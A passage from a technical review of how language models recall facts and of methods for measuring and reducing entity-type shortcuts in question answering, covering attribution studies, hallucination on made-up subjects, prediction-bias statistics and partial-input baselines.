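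Because the final list is a sum over the parts of the network, each word's score is approximately one too, so researchers can calculate how many points a particular head adds to "Italy" and to "Spain". The pointer-sum readers of 2016 instead added up weights over the mentions of a name.

A calculation of this kind shows what a component contributes, but the answer may not depend on that component, since others can compensate. To test whether it does, researchers switch the component off, or replace its output with the output it produces on a different input, and see whether the answer changes.

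### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 statements per model that the model completed correctly. They blocked the final token from reading certain earlier tokens over several consecutive layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

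"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" describes recall as three steps. First, the early layers collect facts about the subject at its last token. For "Iron Man", the words that best match the vector at that token include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 best-matching words are ones Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. Switching off ten early MLPs in a row reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off the attention heads reduced it by less than 30%. Second, information about the relation moves to the final token. Third, heads in the upper layers extract the requested fact from the subject. For 68% of the statements tested on GPT-2, the heads' combined output in at least one layer ranked the model's eventual answer first.

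### Components that raise every country

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the heads more closely and found that many of them do not select the requested fact at all. Their main model was Pythia-2.8b, which they tested on 106 statements covering ten relations. They sorted the components into four groups:

| Component | What it raises | Share of the correct answer's score |
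|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, whether or not the statement asks for them | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many answers that fit the relation, whatever the subject | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, with the correct answer ahead | 27% |
| MLPs at the final token | Many answers that fit the relation, whatever the subject | 30% |

One subject head raises the score of "basketball" even when the statement is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". A relation head for capitals raises the scores of many cities at once, by nearly the same amounts whichever country the statement names. The correct answer scores highest because it gets a boost from both sources. The runners-up are consistent with this explanation. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranks France first, then Belgium, which fits only the relation, and then Paris, which fits only the subject.

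These shares come from attribution, but Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the scores. For statements about countries, their figures imply that the typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 60% to 17% without the subject heads and to less than 2% without the relation heads. For sports, removing the subject heads lowered it only from 51% to 45%, so the balance varies with the relation. In a separate test, they swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between statements about different subjects. Performance did not fall on average for sports and fell slightly on one of two measures for countries, so these heads carry little information about the subject.

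Such a sum can produce the wrong city. Suppose a model has to name the birthplace of a violinist born in Plovdiv, Bulgaria. London occurs far more often than Plovdiv in the training text, and the relation components add more to its score.

| Candidate | Points from the relation | Famous violinist: points from the subject | Total | Probability | Obscure violinist: points from the subject | Total | Probability |
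|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 17% | 0 | 4.0 | 60% |
| Plovdiv | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 77% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 37% |
| violin | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3% |

London's score starts 1.5 points above Plovdiv's, so the model answers "Plovdiv" only if the subject adds more than 1.5 points to Plovdiv's score. The obscure violinist adds only one point, so the model answers "London". That point still raises Plovdiv's probability from 18% to 37%, which shows that the model has some information about the correct answer. The wrong answer is a city because the relation adds nothing to the score of "violin", which stays well below the scores of both cities.

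The head start for frequent cities is the least certain part of the example. Relation heads raise some cities more than others, consistently across subjects, and Chughtai and colleagues remark that heads with several functions generally add more to common words than to rare ones. But they did not test whether a city's head start follows its frequency in the training text.

The larger gap in the evidence is that both groups studied successful recall. Geva and colleagues kept only correct predictions, and Chughtai and colleagues kept statements for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Using their results to explain errors is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Other researchers, whom Ferrando and colleagues cite below, have traced factual errors to two failures, in which either the early MLPs gather too little information about the subject or the upper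 layers fail to extract the right fact. Either failure would reduce the points from the subject but not those from the relation.

### The kind of answer comes before the answer

Geva and colleagues noticed that the relation reaches the final token before the entity does. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured this delay in four newer models. Each test used two prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France and one asking for the language of France. Agarwal copied the final token's activations at a chosen layer from the second prompt into the first. If the model then answered "French", the copied activations had determined the relation. To test the entity, Agarwal copied activations from a prompt about the capital of Japan and checked whether the model answered "Tokyo".

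The table gives the first layer at which copying succeeded more than 40% of the time and continued to do so at the next layer tested:

| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes control | Entity takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%, although the gap shrank to four layers in Llama-3.2-3B at the strictest threshold. In another test, the prompts differed in both relation and country, and numbers from "language of Japan" replaced those from "capital of France". Replacing them in the middle layers usually produced "French", which combines the new relation with the old country, while replacing them in the late layers usually produced "Japanese".

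The entity's own token carries information about the entity from the start. When Agarwal copied the numbers at that token in the early layers, the answer switched in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with about 2% at the final token. For much of the computation, then, the final token carries the type of answer but not the specific answer. If the entity's information reaches the final token only weakly, one would expect an answer of the right type, but Agarwal did not study wrong answers. The tests also used only fill-in-the-blank prompts, and some of them asked for plurals or past tenses instead of facts about named entities.

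### Where the simple account breaks down

GPT-2, GPT-J and the Pythia models date from 2019 to 2023, and their clean division of labour does not carry over completely to other models. It also varies with model size within the Pythia family. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, one relation head raised basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it read only the relation words. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had already copied facts about the player to those words. When they blocked attention from the relation words to the subject, the head raised the same sports for every player.

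*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs play a key role in retrieving facts in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models can reach the same fact by more than one path through the layers. In its tests, the models often could not identify an entity from their internal representation of its last token, even on paths that produced the right answer, so a model does not always need a recognisable representation of an entity before it retrieves a fact about it.

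The additive part of the account has held up better. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which the contributions of several mechanisms again add up to produce the answer. Researchers could also separate the relation from the subject at the final token and move the relation to another prompt.

### Relations that make guessing easy

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong answers directly by asking models 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations. The right response was to decline, but when asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, a model answered "United States".

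Models invented answers more readily for some relations than for others, and Lu and colleagues connect this to how simple the relation is inside the network. For some relations, a single formula turns the numbers $s$ that represent any subject into approximately the numbers $\hat{o}$ that represent its answer:

$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

$W$ and $b$ are the same for every subject. Lu and colleagues fitted the formula to real facts and measured how much closer it came to the correct answer than the subject's own numbers did. In their examples, the relation between a landmark and its country scores 0.94, and that between a company and its chief executive scores 0.62.

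Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered more often, instead of declining, when a relation had a higher score (correlations across relations of 0.58 to 0.84). When the subjects were real, relations with higher scores also had more wrong answers that were real things of the right type (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). One model named Nike as the maker of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting. For less regular relations, models often made up a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father.

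The formula suggests a link to the relation heads. Since $b$ does not depend on the subject, $\hat{o}$ can resemble a country even when $s$ contains nothing useful about the landmark. This link is an interpretation, as Lu and colleagues ran no interventions and describe their evidence as correlational. Relations also differ in how concentrated their answers are, which could make guessing easier for reasons unrelated to the formula. The study's controls reduce but do not remove this concern. The same regularity also has a benefit, because models were more accurate on the more regular relations when they answered questions about real subjects.

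### Features that mark a name as known

A model could avoid such guesses by detecting that it knows nothing about the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signs of this in Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

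One feature was active almost only for known entities and another almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. The second responds to the made-up player Wilson Brown and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". To check that the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

- Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question in a set of 100 about unknown entities, and also a question about a well-known player.
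- Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters made it decline far less often.
- Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and the model then made up facts about Wilson Brown.

The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added signal was also about twice as large as the model's own activations at that point, so the experiment shows what the features can do but gives weaker evidence of how much they do in normal use.

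The features also influence the heads that extract facts, which give more weight to a known entity than to an unknown one. Strengthening the "unknown" feature lowered that weight even for known entities, and strengthening the "known" feature raised it. In the violinist example, a lower weight would mean fewer points for Plovdiv. Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether the resulting answers are frequent names of the right type, which would connect their finding to entity bias.

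Recognising a name is also different from knowing the fact being asked for. A model may know a great deal about a famous violinist but not her birthplace, and a signal that she is known could then make it more likely to answer anyway. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, that tends to be stronger before wrong answers. Its strength distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not alter the feature, so this result is a correlation.

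### When one condition crowds out another

When a question contains several conditions, a model can give an answer that satisfies only the prominent one. Asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chat model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *knowledge overshadowing* for such errors. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), measured them by controlling what models learn.

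The training data contained two groups of statements that share most of their words. For example, "Happy New" continues with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". An overshadowing error occurs when the model gives the common group's answer to a prompt from the rare group, here "Happy Groundhog Year". The *relative hallucination rate* $R$ is the frequency of this error divided by how often the model completes the common group correctly. For the main experiment, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens with this structure, and made the common group 2 to 100 times as large as the rare one. If $P$ is the ratio between the groups, the results followed

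$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Raising the ratio from 2 to 10 therefore adds as many errors as raising it from 10 to 50. The rate grew in the same way with the length of the shared text relative to the distinguishing words, and with the size of the model. These formulas also predicted error rates for existing models that the researchers trained further on ordinary-language tasks, with an average relative error of 8%. They can't hold for every ratio, because the rate would be negative when $P$ is below $P_c$.

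The researchers changed the training data, so in these models the imbalance caused the errors. The African-researcher example is a single case, and nobody varied that model's training data. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. The additive account is a plausible explanation, in which "machine learning" gives Bengio many points and "African" gives any other name too few to overtake him.

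*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) shows how four open-weight models use a year to select among several facts, as when a question asks who led a country in 1990. The year changes the activations at the subject's last token before attention heads read them. It also acts directly on the final token, where MLPs turn it into a preference for the right answer. The two effects add together, and most questions use both. Switching off the contribution that certain heads draw from the subject damaged predictions that had been correct, so at least this route has a causal role. Further tests are needed to determine whether a more frequent name wins when both routes are weak.

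### Frequency when the text contradicts memory

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) ran the original version of Fouilhé and colleagues' false-capital tests, pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. They counted how often each name occurs in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text. Models gave the memorised capital more often for frequently mentioned countries, and in larger models this tendency extended to less frequently mentioned ones. These results are correlational and come from Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

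Yu and colleagues then looked for heads that favor one answer over the other. In Pythia-1.4b, a head in layer 15 added more points to the memorised capital than to the false one. They reversed its effect by multiplying its output by −0.7, and separately strengthened a head that favors the city in the prompt:

| Intervention on Pythia-1.4b | Effect on memorised answers | Effect on answers from the prompt |
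|---|---|---|
| Reversing the memory head | From 43% to 4% | From 26% to 86% |
| Strengthening the head that favors the prompt | Down by about 20 points | Up by 12 points |

Reversing the memory head also made the rates almost the same for rare and common countries and cities, whereas the influence of frequency remained after the other intervention. This suggests that frequency affects these answers largely through the memory head's contribution. Moving the model towards its memory was harder, and strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%.

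The head is specific to geography. It mostly promotes words about places, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, where the model gave more answers that matched neither the memorised answer nor the one in the prompt. The division into memory heads and context heads may also be unstable. Fouilhé and colleagues, who found the frequency effect in only about half of their models, cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads switched roles after a small change in the conflict.

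Their replication does agree with Agarwal's tests on one point, that the entity arrives late. They read off the scores of the two competing capitals after each layer, and in every model family the gap between them became decisive only in the second half of the network. They also asked for each fact without a contradiction, to check whether the model had memorized it. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the capitals, so in most cases there was a memorized answer to compete with the prompt. The smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 recalled none of the book authors, so their answers to those questions are not evidence of how they weigh memory against the prompt.

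Frequency is only one influence on which answer the model gives, and perhaps not the main one. For prompts with a single source, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* ranks the quality of the evidence above the model's certainty about what it learned. It also cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) on six language models. When a passage was added to the prompt, the models abandoned in over 60% of cases an answer they had learned, whether or not the passage was relevant to the question.

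## Measuring how far a model relies on entity cues

Most measurements of entity bias compare a model's answers to two groups of questions, or to two versions of the same questions, that differ in the suspected cue. They need only the model's answers, whereas tracing an answer through the network requires access to its parameters.

### A gap between two groups of questions

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) turned this comparison into a general procedure and called its result *prediction bias*. The procedure starts from a feature, which can be any number a program can calculate for a question and its passage, such as the length of the answer.

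1. Calculate the feature for every question in the test set.
2. Choose a threshold. Questions at or below it form group 1, and the rest form group 2.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from each group and record the model's exact-match score on them. Do this 100 times.
4. For each group, find the range that holds the middle 95% of the 100 scores. Call its lower end *L* (the 2.5% bound) and its upper end *U* (the 97.5% bound).
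5. Subtract the upper end of the weaker group's range from the lower end of the stronger group's. If the ranges overlap, the result is zero.

As a formula, prediction bias is

$$B = \max(0,\; L_1 - U_2,\; L_2 - U_1)$$

Suppose a model answers 86% of the questions in group 1 correctly and 78% of those in group 2. Its scores on random samples of 800 questions vary around these values with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/800}$, where *p* is the group's accuracy, which gives 1.2 points for group 1 and 1.5 points for group 2. The middle 95% of the scores run from about 83.6 to 88.4 in group 1 and from about 75.1 to 80.9 in group 2. Prediction bias is the gap between these two ranges, 83.6 − 80.9 = 2.7 points, or about a third of the actual 8-point difference in accuracy.

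The subtraction makes the measure cautious. Mikula and colleagues put the chance that the true gap is at least as large as the reported one at about 95% (0.975 × 0.975). But the subtraction also takes about five points off every gap, and smaller gaps count as zero. If the model scored 84% and 79%, the two ranges would overlap and its prediction bias would be 0. Yet with some 5,000 questions in each group, a five-point gap is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A model with a prediction bias of 0 can therefore still have a real gap of up to about five points.

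### Counting entities of the type asked for

Mikula and colleagues tested seven features, including the number of named entities in the passage that have the type the question asks for. If the question starts with "who", a named-entity recogniser is used to count the personal names. The paragraph for the question about the Sony hackers contains one date, so the count would be 1. The researchers suspected that several such entities might confuse a model that answers questions by looking for any entity of the right type.

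They trained five readers on SQuAD and tested them on its 10,570 validation questions. They also tested two general-purpose models without further training. T0 had never trained on SQuAD, while Flan-T5 had trained on more than 1,800 tasks, including SQuAD. The table gives prediction bias in points for the entity count and for two other features:

| Who answered | Entities of the type asked for | Distance between the answer and the question's words | Length of the answer |
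|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 2.5 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 3.2 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 2.7 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| T5-Large | 1.6 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.9 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| T0 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 16.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| People | 0.7 | 0.3 | 13.6 |

In the models that show any entity gap, the answer-length gap is three to twelve times as large. But people also have an answer-length gap of 13.6 points, about as large as the models'. Careful readers often disagree about where a long answer ends, so the answer-length gaps are poor evidence of a shortcut. The distance gap is better evidence, since it is 8.6 points for BERT-Base and almost zero for people.

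On the entity count, BERT-Base exceeds the human figure by 1.8 points, RoBERTa-Base by 2.5 and T0 by 4.7, while RoBERTa-Large is nearly level with people. The ratio of BERT-Base's 2.5 to the human 0.7 overstates the relative difference, because the procedure subtracts about five points from both. The actual gaps are probably about eight points for BERT-Base and six for people.

The human figure comes from SQuAD's validation set, for which three annotators marked an answer to each question. Mikula and colleagues scored the annotators against one another and kept the smallest gap, which makes the human figure low. Exact match between annotators also mostly reflects where they start and end an answer, and would seldom show that someone had picked the wrong person, because people rarely do that on SQuAD.

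Small differences between models mean little. With only 100 samples, the ends of the 95% range are uncertain, and repeating the sampling would typically shift prediction bias by about half a point. Mikula and colleagues speculate that RoBERTa-Base has a larger entity gap than BERT-Base because pretraining on more text makes searching for a named entity a more attractive shortcut. But the difference is only 0.7 points, and they trained each model once, which is too little evidence to support an explanation.

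### The same model with different training data

Mikula and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-Large on four datasets in turn and tested each version on the same SQuAD questions, split at the same threshold. One was AdversarialQA, whose questions annotators wrote to defeat a reader. The table shows the score they plot for the weaker group and the prediction bias on top of it:

| Training data | Weaker group | Prediction bias for the entity count |
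|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.5 | 0.9 |
| AdversarialQA | 83.9 | 0.0 |
| Natural Questions | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 56.1 | 3.9 |

Training on Natural Questions gave a larger entity gap than training on TriviaQA, which is surprising because TriviaQA made the same model far more dependent on the other features. On answer length, the TriviaQA version had a gap of 43.2 points. Part of the explanation is that scores near 50% vary more between samples than scores near 90%, so the procedure subtracts more from a weak model's gap. An actual gap of 8 points becomes a prediction bias of 3.3 for a model that scores 90% and 82%, but 1.1 for one that scores 60% and 52%. Undoing the subtraction gives a gap of about 11 points for both the Natural Questions and TriviaQA versions, and about 5 for the SQuAD version.

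A weak model can also hide a bias more directly. If a change in training makes a model worse at the questions it used to answer well, the gap shrinks even though the model has learned nothing new. Mikula and colleagues point this out and always report the score on the weaker group of questions alongside prediction bias.

None of the models with the largest entity gaps (T0 and the versions trained on Natural Questions and TriviaQA) was trained on SQuAD. Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer that doesn't follow SQuAD's answer conventions, and this may happen more often in one group than in the other. Part of these models' gaps could therefore come from unfamiliarity with those conventions rather than a preference for any entity of the right type. F1 scores for the two groups would help settle this, but Mikula and colleagues measured prediction bias only with exact match.

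### What the threshold separates

Mikula and colleagues chose the threshold by trying the possible values and keeping the one that produced the largest prediction bias for BERT-Base. They then used it for every other model. For the entity count, the threshold was 0, so group 1 contains the questions whose passage has no recognised entity of the right type, and group 2 contains all the others.

This grouping is an odd way to look for confusion between candidates, because it puts the Sony question, which has one date, with a question that has ten dates to choose from. A count of zero can also occur because the recogniser missed a name, or presumably because the question, such as a "why" question, doesn't ask for an entity. The two groups may therefore differ mainly in the kinds of question they contain.

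It is unclear which group of questions the models did worse on. The weaker group has 5,006 questions, but Mikula and colleagues do not say whether these are the ones without a matching entity. Prediction bias has no sign, so it does not show the direction of the gap either. If the weaker group is the one without a matching entity, models do better when the passage contains an entity of the right type. That would fit a model that uses type as a cue, but it would contradict the idea that having several candidates makes the model less accurate.

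Searching for the largest gap also inflates it, because the largest of several uncertain estimates is on average too large. The effect should be modest here, since even five unrelated thresholds with the same true gap would add only about a point, and neighbouring thresholds share most of their questions. The measure can also understate the gap for other models and the human annotators, because the threshold was chosen using BERT-Base. Their gaps might be larger at a count of two or three. Mikula and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a lower bound.

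### Harder questions or a biased model

Even with a perfectly placed threshold, a reader that uses no shortcut could show the same gap in accuracy as one that does, because questions with more candidates give it more chances to go wrong. For example, a reader might use the whole question but have a 3% chance of confusing the right person with each other person in the passage. It would correctly answer 97% of questions when the passage names one other person, but only 86% when it names five others.

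Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, kept only questions whose answer is a named entity and split them by whether the passage has one entity of that type or more than one. When there is only one, its type alone gives the answer. They then trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions, varying the share of questions with more than one candidate from 0% to 100%.

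If the gap came only from a habit learned in training, it should close as questions with several candidates became more common. This happened with the habit of looking in the first sentence, where scores on the two groups met once 70% of the training questions had their answers elsewhere. For entity type, scores stayed higher on questions with a single candidate at almost every mixture. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mixture is not enough to remove this shortcut. A simpler explanation is that part of the gap exists because questions with a single candidate are easier. A model trained almost entirely on questions with several candidates has little reason to rely on type alone, yet it still does better when there is only one. Both explanations may be partly right.

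They also estimated how easily a model learns each shortcut. They measured how many bits are needed to encode the correct answers when a model predicts each new portion of the data after training on the earlier portions, so a lower number means faster learning. They built sets of 1,400 SQuAD questions on which only one shortcut worked. BERT needed 4.65 kilobits when the answer was always in the first sentence, 4.94 when it was in the sentence most similar to the question, and 5.75 when it was the only entity of its type. Type matching was also the slowest of the three for RoBERTa on SQuAD, but on Natural Questions both models learned it slightly faster than word matching. Models therefore don't necessarily rely most on type matching in a dataset where it works.

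In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled difficulty by pairing each question with a hard passage and an easy one. They took SQuAD questions starting with "who", "when" or "where" and reworded them by machine translation from English into German, Chinese and back, so that matching words would help less. The hard passage was the original, and the easy passage omitted every sentence that contained another entity of the right type but not the answer. For example, one question asks when Luther graduated. The hard passage gives both 1501, when he entered the University of Erfurt, and 1506, when he received his master's degree, while the easy passage gives only 1506.

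They then trained readers on different mixtures of easy and hard versions and tested them all on the same hard versions. BiDAF's F1 was 69 when every training question was hard and 55 when 90% of them were easy. Its score on the easy versions stayed fairly steady whatever the mixture. On the Luther question, the reader found 1506 after training on hard versions, but when more than 70% of the training questions were easy, it responded only to the answer type that "when" calls for.

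This is stronger evidence than any split of existing questions provides that training can teach a model to rely on entity type. However, the easy versions have shorter passages, so a model trained mostly on them also gets less practice at searching a full passage. A control that deleted unrelated sentences of the same length and left the rivals in place would have separated the two effects.

### Whether tests on other datasets reveal the bias

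Most researchers check for shortcuts less directly, by training a model on one dataset, usually SQuAD, and testing it on another, assuming that a shortcut will stop working there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this assumption with ten SQuAD readers, five of them among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They ranked the readers by their scores on SQuAD and five other datasets, and again by how little they relied on five shortcuts. They measured this reliance with the prediction-bias procedure, as a percentage loss of accuracy.

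They used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings. Ten models form 45 pairs, and τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.51 means the rankings agree on about 34 of the 45 pairs, and a τ of 0.20 means they agree on 27.

| Ranking by score on | τ with reliance on the entity cue | τ with average reliance on five shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
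| NewsQA | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Average of the five other datasets | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| SearchQA | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.20 | 0.09 |

An ordinary SQuAD test was a better guide to a model's reliance on the entity cue than four of the five other datasets. T5-Large scored best on both Natural Questions and NewsQA, but its accuracy falls by 4.65% on average when the shortcuts stop working, compared with 3.61% for the reader that depends on them least.

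The paper's chart and table differ on two averages. The chart gives 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for AdversarialQA, while the table gives 0.87 and 0.78. The rankings printed in the paper give 0.81 for TriviaQA, so the chart is probably right. Either way, TriviaQA has the highest value in the last column.

The entity column is less reliable than the last one. For two unrelated rankings of ten models, τ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the four lowest entity values could easily be due to chance, and the differences between datasets are too small to interpret. The ranking by entity reliance is also uncertain, because the losses run only from 1.1% to 3.7% and five of the ten models lie between 1.8% and 2.5%. Repeating the random sampling could reorder those five. Štefánik and colleagues also define the cue differently from Mikula and colleagues. They describe it as the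 assumption that the answer contains the *first* entity of the right type, but they say they used the earlier study's code, which presumably still counts entities.

A test on another dataset can fail to expose a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. To check for this, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The average loss of accuracy was 3.2% after training on SQuAD and 2.8% to 3.2% after training on AdversarialQA, NewsQA or Natural Questions, but 15.3% after training on TriviaQA and 16.2% after training on SearchQA. TriviaQA and SearchQA are the datasets with program-labelled answers, and BERT's performance fell most on them when Yan and colleagues renamed the answers.

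The dataset that best exposed shortcuts was therefore one of the worst for training. Štefánik and colleagues found no dataset property that explains which datasets make good training data. They suspect that unusual formatting explains the test results. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those of Natural Questions contain references, so a score on them may mostly measure how well a model handles the format.

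### Tests that hide part of the input

Several of the experiments on entity type withheld part of the input, such as most of the question or all of the documents. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the general method in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The tester removes the same part of the input from every training and test example, then trains a new model on what remains. If that model does well on the test examples, many of the dataset's questions can be answered without the missing part. Sugawara and colleagues used a variant of this method, truncating the questions without retraining the model.

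Feng and colleagues accept this inference but warn that a low score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts, because a shortcut may need both parts of the input. They demonstrate this with SNLI, a dataset in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one altered version, they put a code word before each sentence. *A* before the premise and *B* before the hypothesis mean that the premise implies the hypothesis, while *A* with *D* means neither and *A* with *F* means a contradiction. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't help a model that receives only one sentence, but a model that receives both can score 100% from the code words alone.

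They found a milder case in the real dataset. BERT classified 70.1% of the examples correctly from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun solved 15% of the examples that the first model got wrong. A person couldn't tell from the noun "camera" alone whether a boy is crying, but the training examples with "camera" tend to describe people smiling.

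Their warning applies especially to entity type. Weissenborn and colleagues' type-and-context heuristic needs both the question and the passage, so Kaushik and Lipton's low SQuAD scores with the passage alone and the question alone don't rule it out. Jia and Liang's planted sentences did mislead models trained on SQuAD. Of the two tests, only theirs can expose the heuristic, because it gives the model the full question and a sentence in which the cue points to a wrong answer.

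A high score shows how many questions a model could answer from partial input, but the model may not answer them that way when it has the full input. In multiple-choice tests, the method usually gives the model the options without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy without the image or the question on MMMU Pro, an image-based test with ten options per question, and suggests that the growing use of options written by language models makes the problem worse. It adds that a model need not use cues in the options when it also has the question.

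A model can guess correctly from the options alone without taking a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a soda can listed beside Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer from the list that the question is about recycling, which takes real knowledge. The *BenchMarker* program therefore asks language models to answer from the options and also to guess the question. It flags an item only if the answer is right and the guessed question differs from the real one. A version for entity bias could check whether the only person in a list of options is the answer to a "who" question.

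### Comparing the designs

The measured size of a bias depends heavily on the method. ELECTRA-Base has a prediction bias of 2.7 points for the entity count, while an ELECTRA model of the same size lost 16.6 points on AddSent in Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's test. The results are compatible because every AddSent passage contains a planted sentence with a competing answer, and ordinary SQuAD passages seldom contain a similar one. Splitting a dataset therefore measures how much a cue matters on the questions people happened to write, while planting a sentence tests the model when the cue and the right answer conflict.

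It is hard to vary an entity's popularity without changing anything else. PopMCQ, the test in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, keeps the question and the right answer fixed, but its wrong options can differ in plausibility as well as popularity. Lehmann and colleagues instead balanced their questions, which meant discarding most of them.

| Design | What the researcher compares | What it can show | What can confound it |
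|---|---|---|---|
| Split (Mikula and colleagues) | Existing questions with and without a cue | How much of a model's accuracy goes with the cue on natural questions | One group may be harder; the choice of threshold; small or low scores that hide a gap |
| Split with paired passages (Lai and colleagues) | The same question with and without rival entities | Whether training on easy questions teaches a model to rely on type | Passages differ in length; automatic rewording adds errors |
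| Truncated question or other missing input (Sugawara and colleagues) | Scores with full and with partial input | How many questions a model could answer from the remaining part | The model may not use that route when it has everything; a low score misses cues that need both parts (Feng and colleagues) |
| Planted distractor (Jia and Liang) | The same passage with and without a sentence about a wrong entity | Whether a model checks which entity a sentence is about | Type, shared words and position change together; the worst of several attempts overstates the loss |
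| Swapped name (Yan and colleagues; Longpre and colleagues) | The same passage with different names | Whether the answer depends on a particular name or on memory | Unfamiliar names may be harder to process; edits can make the passage false or odd |
| Controlled popularity (*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*; Lehmann and colleagues) | Questions in which fame points towards or away from the right answer | Whether fame changes a model's choice | Famous options may be more or less plausible; if every wrong option is famous, every error looks like a preference for fame |

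## Methods that reduce the bias

If researchers can describe a bias precisely enough to build a model that relies only on it, they can use that model to train a better one. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) developed this approach as an alternative to cleaning up the data. The method keeps every training question but changes what the model learns from it, whereas Onishi and colleagues had to discard half of their questions to make simple rules useless on Who-did-What.

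### Training next to a biased model

Clark and colleagues first train a *bias-only model*, which receives only the cue they want to neutralise. They then train the main model by combining the two models' probabilities for each training question and adjusting only the main model to improve the combined answer. After training, the main model answers alone.

The simplest way to combine them is the *bias product*. If the main model gives candidate *j* the probability $p_j$ and the bias-only model gives it $b_j$, the combined probability is

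$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{p_j\, b_j}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

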